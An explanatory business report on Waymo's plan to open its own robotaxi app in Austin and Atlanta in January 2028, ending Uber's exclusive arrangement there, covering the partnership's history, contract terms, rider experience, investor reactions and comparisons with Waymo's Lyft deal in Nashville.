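# Waymo's plan to offer its own app in Austin and Atlanta and end Uber's exclusive hold on its robotaxis there

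## How Waymo rides came to be sold only through Uber in Austin and Atlanta

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, plans to open its own ride-hailing app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Until then, people in the two cities can hail Waymo's cars only through the Uber app, as they have since 2025.

The plan became public on 24 July 2026, when an Uber spokesperson confirmed that Waymo had given notice. The present fleet will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028, when the current contract ends, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*.

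A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver; the industry also calls it an autonomous vehicle, or AV. Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Its main product is the Waymo Driver, the system of sensors, computers and software that drives the car. In most of its cities, Waymo also sells the rides through its own app (formerly Waymo One, now usually just the Waymo app), which offers only Waymo cars. By July 2026, it operated in 11 US metropolitan areas without Uber and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026).

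Uber, which started in 2010, runs a ride-hailing phone app that matches riders with nearby cars and takes payment. Human drivers provide nearly all of the rides. Uber once planned to replace some of those drivers with robotaxis of its own design, and that effort led to a court case with Waymo years before the two companies became partners.

### From lawsuit to partnership

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Uber had stolen its self-driving technology after poaching one of its engineers. The dispute centred on Otto, a start-up that Uber had bought. The case went to trial a year later, and the companies settled after five days. Uber paid in shares, not cash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber reaches settlement with Waymo in trade secrets trial*. Fortune's *Uber settles trade secrets lawsuit with Alphabet's Waymo unit* (2018) reported that the shares amounted to 0.34% of Uber, worth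 about $245 million at a $72 billion valuation, and that Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software.

Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, said the company still did not believe it had received any trade secrets, though he acknowledged that a couple of Waymo employees might have left with Google files. The settlement of its lawsuit against Uber made Waymo a small shareholder in the company.

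Uber kept its self-driving programme for almost three more years. In 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and *Uber and Waymo are rolling out robotaxi services in Atlanta* (Liedtka, 2025) describes that crash as the start of the events that led to the programme's sale. Uber sold the programme in December 2020 to Aurora Innovation, a start-up. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received 26% of the company, according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020). At the same time, Aurora (2020) announced a strategic partnership with Uber to bring Aurora's driving system to a wide market.

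Uber has followed the same approach ever since, supplying riders while other companies build the self-driving system. By June 2025 it had 18 robotaxi partnerships around the world. It wants to be an aggregator, an app that sells rides in many suppliers' cars. Robotaxis were still a very small part of its business then. Uber was on pace for about 1.5 million driverless trips a year, including deliveries. In press releases, it reported 58 billion total trips since its founding as of March 2025 and 72 billion as of June 2026, or more than ten billion trips a year between those dates.

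Waymo joined Uber's list of partners in May 2023. Waymo (2023) described the deal as a multi-year partnership that would start in Phoenix with "a set number" of its cars, for passenger trips and local deliveries through Uber Eats. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-CEO, cited Uber's customer network as the deal's appeal. Passenger rides began that October across more than 225 square miles of the Phoenix area.

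The Phoenix arrangement differed from what came later in two ways. Waymo kept its own app running in the city, so Uber was an extra way to reach the same service. Waymo also ran the fleet itself, a point that appears in Kowatek's *Waymo just popped up on the Uber app in Austin*. Waymo could therefore try out Uber's customers while giving up very little. (The pilot ended in June 2026, as Popa (2026), in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, reported.)

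Waymo first planned to offer rides in Austin through its own app. When the Phoenix rides started, Waymo (2023) told riders that the app was available in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles "and soon, Austin". Eleven months later, the company had decided to offer its Austin rides only through Uber.

### The agreement of September 2024

On 13 September 2024, Uber and Waymo announced that they would bring Waymo's cars to Austin and Atlanta in early 2025. They said in a joint release that the service would be available "only on the Uber app" and that Uber would manage and dispatch the fleet of electric Jaguar I-PACEs, which would "grow to hundreds over time".

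Waymo had already begun driverless rides for its employees in Austin. Waymo (2024) said it would let a limited number of early riders into its own app, Waymo One, in the following weeks and then move all its Austin rides to Uber in 2025. So a few people in Austin have already hailed a Waymo through Waymo One.

When Waymo agreed to offer rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber, it already had a working app of its own and was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week in three cities. In the release, Mawakana spoke only of bringing driverless rides to more people. CBS News interpreted the deal as a way to enter new markets more quickly, through an app that people there already had on their phones, and linked the hurry to Waymo's losses. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results, but its "Other Bets" division lost $2.15 billion in the first half of 2024, and Waymo was thought to account for most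 of that. Waymo did not give this explanation itself, though it is consistent with what Mawakana had said about Uber's customers in 2023.

Khosrowshahi offered owners of expensive robotaxis high utilisation, Lung (2024) reported in *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros*. Utilisation is how busy a car is, and the industry measures it either as paid trips per car per day or as the share of a car's available time that it spends serving riders. His argument rested on what he called a hybrid network, one app that can send either a robotaxi or a human driver to a request. Demand for rides has sharp peaks, so a company with only robotaxis must either buy enough cars for the peak and leave many of them idle the rest of the day, or turn riders away when it is busiest. On a hybrid network, human drivers can take the peak, and the robotaxis can stay busy all day.

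Uber's shares rose 6.5% on the day of the news, and Alphabet's rose 1.8%. The gap is weak evidence about which company got the better terms, because Waymo is a far smaller part of Alphabet than ride-hailing is of Uber.

### The launches, and how the fleet grew

Uber opened an interest list in its app in February 2025 and began offering public Waymo rides in Austin on 4 March. The first service area covered 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through Downtown to Montopolis. Rides in Atlanta began on 24 June, on surface streets only, across 65 square miles from Downtown to Buckhead and Capitol View. Both service areas were much smaller than Waymo's in Phoenix.

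The companies have disclosed the size of the fleet only occasionally. Uber would not say how many cars it had in Austin at the start. Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025) reported only that the fleet would start small and reach hundreds of vehicles across the two cities over the next few years. The first firm figure came with the Atlanta launch, when Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's autonomous business, wrote in *Atlanta* (2025) that there were 100 Waymos on Uber in Austin.

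A year later AVOMO, the firm that looks after Uber's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta, described itself as managing around 400 autonomous vehicles in the two cities. The figure appears in a 2 June 2026 release from WeRide (2026), a Chinese robotaxi company, announcing a service in Madrid with Uber and AVOMO. AVOMO did not split the number between Austin and Atlanta or name the make of car. But Waymo was the only robotaxi company on Uber in either city, so nearly all of the 400 should be Waymos.

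The companies had kept their promise of "hundreds" of vehicles within about fifteen months of the Austin launch. Waymo's other cities were also growing quickly. Across all its cities, Waymo gave about 250,000 paid rides a week in June 2025 and had doubled that by July 2026. It had not announced another city with Uber since Atlanta.

### What happens when a rider asks for a car

Riders in Austin and Atlanta cannot specifically request a Waymo. They use the Uber app to request an UberX, Uber Comfort, Uber Comfort Electric or Uber Electric (Uber Green in the early announcements), and Uber may send a Waymo. Uber never sends one for larger cars, shared rides, the Premier service, trips to or from either city's airport, or requests from teenagers' accounts.

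If the trip qualifies, Uber may match the rider with a Waymo. Waymo tells riders that requests close to an available car get priority and that it cannot guarantee a Waymo every time. Riders can improve their chances by turning on "Autonomous vehicles" under Ride Preferences in the Uber app's settings, though Uber does not say by how much. The clearest difference from Waymo's own app, where every car is a Waymo, is that Uber riders cannot be sure of getting one.

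A rider matched with a Waymo sees a pop-up on the confirmation screen and can tap "Accept ride" or switch to a car with a driver. Uber sends the Waymo only after the rider accepts. Anyone who declines or doesn't answer in time automatically gets a human driver, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026).

Uber's instructions are a little unclear on whether riders must turn on the setting to be offered a Waymo. At the Austin launch, Uber presented the setting as a way to boost the odds of getting a Waymo, and used "opt in" to mean accepting a particular car. Its July 2026 page tells riders that they need to "opt in and accept the match", which could mean that riders who have never touched the setting will get no offers. This ambiguity affects any count of how many riders turn down a Waymo, since the count depends on who is offered one.

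The car arrives with the rider's initials showing on its roof dome. The rider taps "Unlock car" in the Uber app, which also has a button for the trunk, and then starts the trip from the app or from inside the car. The car holds up to four people, and no one may sit in the driver's seat. It waits seven minutes, or longer if the rider has reached it and needs time to settle. During the trip, riders can choose the music and temperature on a screen, according to Uber's Austin page, and can call for help through that screen or the Uber app.

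After a Waymo trip, Uber asks the rider for a rating, as it does with a human driver. In June 2025, Maredia put the average for Waymo trips in Austin at 4.9 stars. That is a good score, but it comes from riders who accepted a driverless car when they could have had a human driver, and many of them had probably sought out a Waymo.

A rider who requests an UberX and accepts a Waymo pays what the UberX would have cost with a driver, and sees that fare before confirming. The app does not prompt for a tip after a driverless ride, according to Engadget's *Waymo and Uber's Austin robotaxi expansion begins today*, so a Waymo is somewhat cheaper for people who normally tip. Equal pricing also means that Waymo's rides sell at whatever Uber is charging for the same class of ride at that moment, with no visible premium for the people who most want a robotaxi.

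The matching system helps riders who just want to get somewhere, because Uber sends a human driver if every Waymo is busy or far away. On Waymo's own app, the same riders would have to wait or open a different app.

### Who does what

The September 2024 release divided the work between the companies in a couple of sentences. Uber provides fleet management, which means cleaning, charging, repairing and parking the cars at depots. Waymo remains responsible for testing and operating the Waymo Driver, for roadside assistance and for "certain rider support functions". Later announcements and the two companies' help pages fill in some of the detail:

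| Task | Who does it in Austin and Atlanta |
|---|---|
| Taking the request, setting the fare, collecting payment | Uber |
| Dispatch: deciding which car goes to which rider, and where cars wait between rides | Uber |
| Cleaning, charging, repair and depots | Uber, through its contractor AVOMO |
| Driving the car | Waymo |
| Rescuing a car that is stuck on the road | Waymo |
| Helping a rider during a trip | Both, through the Uber app or the screen in the car |
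| Returning lost property | Uber's support team |
| Watching the cabin cameras | Waymo |

AVOMO belongs to Moove Cars Group, whose chief executive said in June 2026 that it had worked with Uber in the United States for nearly two years. That would mean the relationship began around the time of the Waymo agreement. AVOMO has more than 200 workers in the two cities, or about one for every two cars, so a driverless fleet still needs a lot of human labour, most of it now at the depot.

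Some of these tasks are split awkwardly between companies, such as dealing with a dirty car. Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now* says Waymo uses its cabin cameras partly to check that cars are clean. But the car goes back to a depot that Uber is responsible for, and the person who cleans it works for AVOMO. The rider has dealt only with Uber, but may well blame Waymo, whose name people associate with the car.

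Dispatch is another such case. Uber decides where a car should go, and the Waymo Driver works out how to drive there. But somebody also has to decide where dozens of empty cars should go when demand is low, and which streets they should use, and neither company has published rules for that. When empty Waymos were circling a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in May 2026, Waymo blamed Uber's routing.

In its other cities, Waymo is responsible for both the app and the driving. In Austin and Atlanta, it handed Uber the app and the depots, along with direct contact with riders before and after the trip. Running the depots meant that Uber had to look after the cars, which its human drivers generally do themselves.

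### What the exclusive terms covered

In this report, "exclusivity" means the contract terms that make Uber the only app for Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta and, by Uber's account, keep other robotaxi companies off Uber there. The evidence for these two restrictions is not equally strong.

Both companies announced the restriction on Waymo in 2024 and have repeated it many times since. The 2024 release contains nothing about a restriction on Uber. That came to light in July 2026, when Uber's spokesperson said that Waymo's separate launch "would end Waymo's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta" and allow Uber to launch with other AV companies in the two cities. Waymo did not immediately respond to questions that day, so this rests on Uber's word. Uber's rider pages offer some support, because they list only Waymo in Austin and Atlanta even though Uber had been adding robotaxi partners around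 the world and was already announcing deals with Cruise, BYD and Wayve in 2024.

If Uber's account is right, it agreed to depend on a single supplier in these two cities in exchange for the most advanced robotaxis in the country. That would have gone against its strategy as an aggregator, which is to have as many suppliers as it can get, partly so that no single one can dictate terms to it.

The terms bound only Waymo and Uber, so other robotaxi companies could open in the same cities with their own apps. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human supervisor in the passenger seat, and Amazon's Zoox had plans for Atlanta. The terms also applied only in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo continued to compete with Uber for riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

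Waymo and Uber have disclosed which cities their contract covers, who does which job, what the rider pays and roughly how large they planned the fleet to be, but not how they divide the fare. Both declined to explain the split when reporters asked in February 2025, according to a copy of a Verge article at thevergetoday.pages.dev. They also have not disclosed whether Waymo must supply a minimum number of cars, whether Uber must deliver a minimum number of trips, or what either would owe for falling short. It is unclear who pays for the depots.

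The missing revenue split is the most serious gap. If Uber takes a large enough share of each fare, a busy robotaxi on Uber can earn Waymo less than a quieter one on Waymo's own app. Without the split, outsiders can compare how many trips the cars make under each arrangement but can't tell which arrangement earns Waymo more.

The end dates were not public in 2024 either, and became known only when Waymo gave notice. Vimal (2026) reported in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* that, according to Uber, the current contract allows Waymo to enter the two cities on its own from January 2028. The contract runs until at least May 2028. The companies therefore seem to have agreed early on to about four months in which Waymo could sell rides through its own app while its existing cars were still operating on Uber.

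## What Waymo has decided, and what changes in January and May 2028

Waymo has decided to sell rides through its own app in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028. It has not said that it will take its cars off Uber. Much of the news coverage has treated launching the app and leaving Uber as one decision, partly because the first report, in July 2026, said Waymo might leave the partnership, and Uber responded by confirming a narrower change.

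### The July report and Uber's response

On Friday 24 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Waymo was considering ending its partnership with Uber. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who described conversations inside Waymo about leaving. One of them said the companies were "pursuing diverging objectives". The report also listed complaints that each company had made about the other, over service, safety and money. (AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028* puts the report on 25 July, but Reuters was already covering it on the 24th.)

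Reuters could not verify the story or immediately reach either company. But an Uber spokesperson confirmed to CNBC and Bloomberg that day that Waymo had given notice of its plan to open its own app, according to The Next Web.

The evidence for the notice is much stronger than the evidence for an exit. Uber confirmed receiving the notice, and Waymo's co-CEO has since discussed the plan publicly. The reports of a possible exit rely on anonymous accounts of internal conversations. Those accounts may well be accurate, but they describe an option that Waymo was considering and may never take.

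Uber's spokesperson said Waymo's app would open "alongside their existing deployment with Uber". The spokesperson also said Uber would become free to bring other robotaxi companies onto its app in both cities, "which we will be prepared to do", Transport Topics reported. Uber did not name any of those companies.

Uber described its freedom to add other robotaxi companies in Austin and Atlanta as a result of Waymo launching its own app there. If the contract works that way, Uber can't add one before January 2028, and it might have to wait longer if Waymo launches late.

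Waymo's comment to the Financial Times, which Vimal quoted in an account of the newspaper's report, was much vaguer. "We believe in a vibrant and collaborative AV ecosystem", the company said, one that "provides riders with a choice in how they experience this technology". Waymo didn't mention the notice, deny that it had talked about leaving, or say that it planned to stay on Uber after the contract ends. But it had reason to keep quiet about staying in any case, since it may soon be negotiating a new contract and would gain little by promising to sign one.

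### What was new in November

In an interview Bloomberg reported on 4 November 2026, Waymo's co-CEO, Mawakana, explained why the company wanted its own app in Austin and Atlanta. She said booking through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot" because the rider might get a Waymo or a human driver.

Waymo's January 2028 launch leaves its contract with Uber in place through May, and both dates had been public since July. Many outlets still covered the interview as though the companies had just split up. For example, Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026), published the next day, announces the end of the partnership in its headline but mostly describes the end of exclusivity. It also contrasts a contract "originally scheduled to run through May 2028" with a "newly announced timeline" of January, which makes it sound as if Waymo had cut the contract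 short.

EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*, published on 6 November, described the Waymo app more carefully, as an extra way to book, and noted that Uber would keep listing Waymo rides for as long as the companies' agreement lasted.

Riders in both cities can still hail a Waymo through Uber, as they could before the November 2026 interview. In the interview, a senior Waymo executive explained the plan on the record. The details reported in July had come from Uber and unnamed sources.

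Uber's position hardly changed. According to Ubergizmo, Uber told TechCrunch that it intended to keep Waymo's cars on its app for as long as the two companies had an agreement, and that it remained committed to working with many other robotaxi companies.

### What riders will be able to do, and when

Riders will see the first change in January 2028, and there may be a second in May, when the contract expires. The reports give only the months, so the two apps could overlap under the current contract for three to five months.

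| What a rider in Austin or Atlanta can do | Now (December 2026) | From January 2028 | After May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hail a Waymo in the Uber app | Yes, if Uber matches the trip with one | Yes | Unknown |
| Hail a Waymo in the Waymo app | No | Yes | Yes, on Waymo's present plan |
| Be sure of getting a Waymo when requesting a ride | No, though a setting in the Uber app improves the odds | Yes, in the Waymo app, if a car is available | Yes, in the Waymo app, if a car is available |
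| Get another company's robotaxi in the Uber app | No | Possibly; Uber says it will be prepared to offer this | Possibly |
| Get a human driver in the Uber app | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who only use Uber may notice little change in January 2028, because Uber will still be able to send either a Waymo or a human driver. The change matters most to people who specifically want a driverless car, because they will no longer have to rely on Uber to match them with one.

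It is less clear which cars the Waymo app will use. Uber has said that the "current fleet" will stay on its platform until at least May 2028. That suggests Waymo will need additional cars for its own app in January. If so, the number of additional cars will largely determine how useful the app is in its first few months. If there are only a few, waits would be long, even with many Waymos already carrying Uber passengers.

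One car could in principle take requests from both apps, but neither company has announced such a plan, and it would be awkward because Uber currently decides where the cars go. Uber's phrase also doesn't make clear whether any cars that Waymo adds in the two cities between now and 2028 would join the fleet on Uber or be held back for Waymo's own launch.

The July and November reports also leave out the Waymo app's fares, which parts of each city it will cover, and whether it will offer trips to the airports, which Waymos on Uber don't serve. Riders might well see different prices for a Waymo in the two apps, whereas only Uber sets the price now.

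### Whether any Waymos will stay on Uber after May 2028

By early December 2026, neither company had announced what would happen to the cars on Uber once the contract ends. Transport Topics reported that the cars would stay "through at least May 2028", while according to Vimal, Uber expects to offer them until May 2028, when the agreement expires. "At least" allows for an extension but doesn't commit Waymo to one. In November, Uber promised to carry Waymo's cars for as long as there is an agreement, a promise it can keep even if the agreement ends that May.

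Vimal also gives the most specific account of Waymo's intentions, reporting that Waymo plans "at first" to take direct bookings alongside Uber, as it does in Nashville with Lyft, Uber's main American rival. Waymo has not ruled out a complete separation. Nashville shows that Waymo is willing to share a city with a ride-hailing company when it can also sell rides itself. A new contract without exclusivity would give it much the same arrangement in Austin and Atlanta.

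Phoenix suggests the opposite, since the companies did not renew their agreement there when it expired. It is the only one of their contracts that has run out, so it deserves some weight as a precedent. But Waymo ran the Phoenix fleet itself, which made leaving Uber easy. If Waymo left Uber in Austin and Atlanta, someone would have to take over the care of several hundred cars.

The order of the two dates probably helps Waymo. By May 2028 it will have a few months of evidence on how many people in each city use its own app. It can then leave Uber or ask for better terms if demand there is strong, or try to renew if it is weak. Uber will also learn something from those months, particularly if another robotaxi company is on its app by then. But Uber has much less control over the result, because it can't keep Waymo's cars without Waymo's consent.

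In November 2025, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, called his company's deal with Waymo a "situationship". The Next Web interpreted the remark to mean that Waymo has the upper hand in any such partnership because it controls the cars, the software and, increasingly, the relationship with riders.

### How investors reacted

Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.9% on 24 July, to $65.56. Mandayam and Rooprai reported that the shares ended the day down 4.3%, their lowest close in more than a year. Alphabet's shares rose by less than 1%.

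That is a large fall for a change in two cities about a year and a half away. Losing every Waymo in both cities would barely affect Uber's total number of trips, so investors were presumably reacting to what the news suggested about Uber's future elsewhere. They also learned of the notice and the possible exit on the same day, so the share price can't show how they would have responded to the notice alone.

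They had been anxious for months, according to Transport Topics, because Waymo had not named a new city with Uber since rides began in Atlanta in June 2025. In that time, Waymo had opened in six more cities with its own app. Uber's shares dropped after almost every Waymo announcement that left Uber out. They feared that Waymo would eventually take riders away from Uber, which had its first full year of profit only in 2023.

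By contrast, Uber's shares rose more than 8% on the day the Atlanta service opened, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Waymo had already said it would enter Miami and Washington, D.C., through its own app, so investors could have seen that Austin and Atlanta might be exceptions. They seem to have recognized this only gradually, as Waymo opened in more cities without Uber.

Waymo also had plenty of money to expand alone. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Uber kept announcing partnerships with other robotaxi companies in the United States, the Middle East and Europe, but these did little to reassure investors. By the day of the July report, Uber's shares had fallen almost 20% since the start of the year.

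Waymo has kept expanding its service since giving notice. On 2 September it began gradually opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, where tens of thousands of people had signed up. This brought it to 14 cities, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). That count probably leaves out Austin and Atlanta, since it equals the 11 metropolitan areas Waymo served without Uber in July plus the three new ones.

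The market's reaction to the November interview is much harder to interpret, because Uber filed its quarterly results the same day, before trading opened in New York. Gross bookings, the total customers pay for rides and deliveries, had risen 20% from a year earlier to $59.8 billion, and trips had risen 16% to 4.1 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

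At 2:40 that afternoon, Uber's shares were at $71.26, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026) reported as a gain of about 4.4% from the day's opening price of $68.24. Investors also had other robotaxi news that day. On the earnings call, Khosrowshahi set a target of more than 2,000 driverless vehicles by 2027. If the interview hurt Uber's shares, the effect was too small to distinguish from the effects of the day's other news.

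A small effect would make sense, because investors had known both 2028 dates for more than three months. Uber's shares had also recovered to slightly above the roughly $69 they traded at just before the July report. But Uber's bookings were growing quickly, which was a separate reason to buy, so the recovery doesn't mean investors had stopped worrying about Waymo.

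## Waymo's case for its own app

Waymo's fullest public explanation of its plan is Mawakana's November 2026 interview with Emily Chang on Bloomberg's *The Circuit*. She argued that Waymo needed Uber when it was small, but has since outgrown having Uber as its only way to reach riders in Austin and Atlanta.

### What Mawakana said about Uber

Mawakana's word "crapshoot", which made the headlines, described a rider's chance of getting a Waymo, not the quality of Uber's service or the partnership as a whole. She said that Waymo took on partners in the early days "because we didn't have the scale", and that this left riders asking, "Will I get a Waymo? Will I not get a Waymo?" In the same interview she called working with Uber "a really important part of our journey", according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026).

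"Scale" could mean cars or customers. When Waymo signed the Austin and Atlanta deal, it already knew how to run a service alone, but it probably had few cars to spare for two new cities, and few people there had its app. EconoTimes emphasises customers in its account of the interview, reporting that Waymo first turned to Uber for its broad base of riders. The deal helped with both shortages, because Uber's customers already had its app and its human drivers could pick up anyone a Waymo couldn't.

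Mawakana also said customers increasingly want one app that works the same way everywhere, especially people from San Francisco and other places where they already use Waymo's app. A San Franciscan visiting Austin today has to book through Uber and may get a human driver. This argument was weak in 2024, when Waymo gave paid rides in only three cities. It grows stronger with each city Waymo adds, because more people have the app and Austin and Atlanta look more like exceptions.

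Her last and most general reason was that "It's important for us to have that relationship with the rider". She added that riders "in those markets", which EconoTimes took to mean Austin and Atlanta, had told Waymo so. She didn't say how many riders had complained or asked for a Waymo app, so the evidence of demand is Waymo's own summary of its feedback. Keen Waymo users plausibly find the present system annoying, but they are also the people most likely to write to Waymo.

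### The odds of getting a Waymo

A rider who wants a Waymo can't count on getting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that riders in Austin make 100 requests in an hour that a Waymo could serve, and Waymo's cars have time for 20 of them. If Uber treated every request alike, each rider would have a one-in-five chance of getting one.

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 riders have opted in to robotaxis and that Uber serves them first. All 20 Waymo rides go to those 40 people, so each has at most a one-in-two chance of getting one. The odds would be lower in practice because some cars would be too far from the riders who want them. Even at one in two, a person who rides out and back under the same conditions would get a Waymo both ways only about a quarter of the time.

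For people who want a driverless car, Mawakana's complaint is therefore a fair one, at least when Waymos are scarce.

Every ride booked through Waymo's own app would be in a robotaxi, but the app wouldn't remove the shortage. If the same 40 riders open an app with the same 20 rides, 20 of them will go without. Waymo could make them wait, but if 40 new requests came in every hour and nobody gave up, the queue would grow by 20 each hour. It could also raise the price until only 20 people still wanted to ride. On Uber, the other 20 would have gotten rides from human drivers.

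Some riders will still prefer the Waymo app. It shows them the wait and the fare before they commit, and someone who strongly prefers a driverless car may be happy to wait fifteen minutes for one. But the app leaves them to choose between waiting, paying more and going elsewhere. If Waymo had enough cars for 40 rides an hour, these riders would not face the uncertainty on either app, provided Uber served them first.

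Uber could offer the same guarantee by adding a Waymo-only option to its app, though riders would face the same long waits at busy times. So the uncertainty is a good argument for changing how people book a Waymo, but it doesn't show that Waymo has to own the app. The stronger reasons for owning the app are commercial.

### What Waymo gains by owning the app

Uber now sets Waymo fares in Austin and Atlanta and charges the same as for a ride with a human driver. With its own app, Waymo could charge more to people who especially want a driverless car, or cut prices to fill cars at quiet times. It could also run its own promotions. Mawakana told students at Stanford's business school that Waymo gave riders in Los Angeles a credit when they combined a Waymo trip with public transport (McDowell, 2026). A similar offer in Austin would currently need Uber's cooperation.

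Waymo would also control waiting times, because it would decide where empty cars go and which request each one takes. Riders would go to Waymo for support, whereas now they may need Uber's team for one problem and Waymo's for another.

The data about riders may be worth more than any of this. Waymo learns where its cars pick people up and drop them off, whichever app they use. Uber also sees which requests went to human drivers, which riders checked a fare without booking, and which customers return every morning. That information would help Waymo decide how many cars to add and where. It isn't clear how much of it Uber already shares.

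Direct contact with riders can help Waymo improve its service. Mawakana described how riders with poor eyesight have no human driver to help them find the car, so Waymo added a feature that lets them make the car honk so they can walk towards the sound. It is easier to learn about such needs directly from riders than through a partner.

Waymo would no longer share the fare with Uber on trips booked through its own app. Nobody outside the companies knows how large Uber's share is. If it were, hypothetically, 20%, Waymo could give 20% fewer trips at the same prices and take in as much money. But Uber also looks after the cars and handles many of the riders' problems. Waymo would have to do that work or pay someone else to do it, so it wouldn't keep the whole 20%.

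The saving would help Waymo, which still loses a great deal of money, but even a generous saving would barely reduce those losses. The roughly 400 cars in Austin and Atlanta are only about a tenth of Waymo's fleet. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division lost almost as much in those three months as in the first half of 2024, before the Uber deal.

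The value of the brand is harder to measure, but it probably matters more to Waymo. Mawakana told the Stanford students that Waymo plans to use the Waymo Driver for local deliveries and long-haul trucks, and to license it to carmakers for privately owned cars. She said Waymo began with ride-hailing because it lets the company teach people about the technology. On that view, a ride also advertises a car that the passenger might buy in ten years. Uber's riders see Waymo's name when they accept the ride, so the present arrangement already builds the brand somewhat. But they may remember the trip as Uber's, and they will look for the next one in Uber's app.

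### How large Waymo has become

Waymo now has the scale to enter a city alone. In November 2026 it had roughly 4,000 vehicles in the United States and was giving more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to the Bloomberg report that Slashdot excerpted. In September 2024 it was giving about a fifth as many trips.

Waymo's recent growth is clearer in the number of places it serves than in the number of rides. The Next Web's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after nearly three years* gave the same figures for vehicles and weekly trips in June, when Waymo served 11 metropolitan areas. The figure for weekly trips, "more than 500,000", is a minimum, so the true number may have risen a good deal since then. Waymo could also have been spreading a similar number of cars over a larger area, which would tend to lengthen waits.

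In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo sells rides through its own app in all five places. Uber's first Waymo service areas in Austin and Atlanta totaled 102 square miles.

Waymo is also putting cheaper cars on the road. The Ojai, a van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for it, costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar I-PACE, according to The Next Web's report on Phoenix. This matters for Mawakana's complaint because Waymo can buy more cars for the same money, and more cars make a Waymo easier to get. By January 2028, Waymo may be able to open its app in Austin and Atlanta with far more cars than it could have spared in 2025.

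### Other ways into a city

Waymo can run its own app and have another company clean, charge and repair the cars, because that company needs no contact with riders. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo chose Moove, which manages electric vehicle fleets, for Miami and the car rental company Avis Budget Group for Dallas. Riders in both cities book through Waymo.

Lyft (2025) announced that riders in Nashville would be able to hail Waymo's cars on the Waymo app first and on Lyft later, and that its subsidiary Flexdrive would run the depot. Waymo's *Bringing fully autonomous rides to Nashville, in partnership with Lyft* (2025) described the deal as pairing Waymo's own ride-hailing service with Lyft's experience in looking after fleets.

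| City | Where riders can book a Waymo | Who looks after the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and Atlanta | Uber app | Uber, through AVOMO |
| Nashville | Waymo app and Lyft app | Lyft, through Flexdrive |
| Miami and Dallas | Waymo app | Moove and Avis Budget Group |

Lyft's riders in Nashville could get a Waymo from 9 September 2026. The same cars serve both Waymo's app and Lyft's, and the companies assign them based on where the cars are, how far they are from the rider and how many are free, according to Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026). This arrangement is closer than any Waymo had with Uber in Phoenix, where Uber had just over a dozen Waymos. Flexdrive, which Lyft bought in 2020 to supply rental cars to its drivers, looks after the Nashville fleet whichever app a rider uses. Lyft planned to open an 80,000-square-foot depot there in the autumn to handle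 hundreds of Waymos.

Jeremy Bird, a Lyft executive vice president, told Axios that Lyft would hold itself most accountable for keeping the cars busy "regardless of what app it's on". That is a useful promise for Waymo, because a ride-hailing company that also runs the depot might otherwise be tempted to favour its own customers. (Neither company has published how it divides the cars when both apps are busy.)

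Lyft riders in Nashville, like Uber riders in Austin, can't be sure whether they'll get a Waymo. Lyft riders choose an ordinary class of ride, such as Standard or Extra Comfort, and may be matched with a Waymo at no extra charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. But anyone in Nashville who wants to be sure of getting one can use the Waymo app. Waymo evidently doesn't mind another company offering its cars on those terms, as long as riders can also book with it directly.

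The deal seems to be going well enough for Lyft to want more of it. In November, Lyft planned to enlarge the Waymo fleet in Nashville and develop its driverless services there, including to the airport, according to *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* (Tessier, 2026). Bird said Lyft wanted to prove the model in Nashville and then expand it. But he said this on the day the service opened on Lyft, and a few months are too short to show whether either company earns more this way.

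Waymo's deal with Lyft in Nashville strengthens its case against exclusivity more than any of Mawakana's remarks do. Lyft, a large ride-hailing company, will bring riders to Waymo and run its depot while Waymo keeps its own app. But Lyft is smaller than Uber and had more reason to accept such terms, so Uber may decide that it doesn't need to.

### Finding riders without Uber

The main objection to Waymo's plan is that it will have to find its own riders. Uber's customers in Austin and Atlanta can be offered a Waymo without looking for one. With its own app, Waymo will have to persuade people to install it and then to open it before they open Uber. Axios named riders and the infrastructure to service the cars as two things that Waymo "really needs" and that Lyft can offer.

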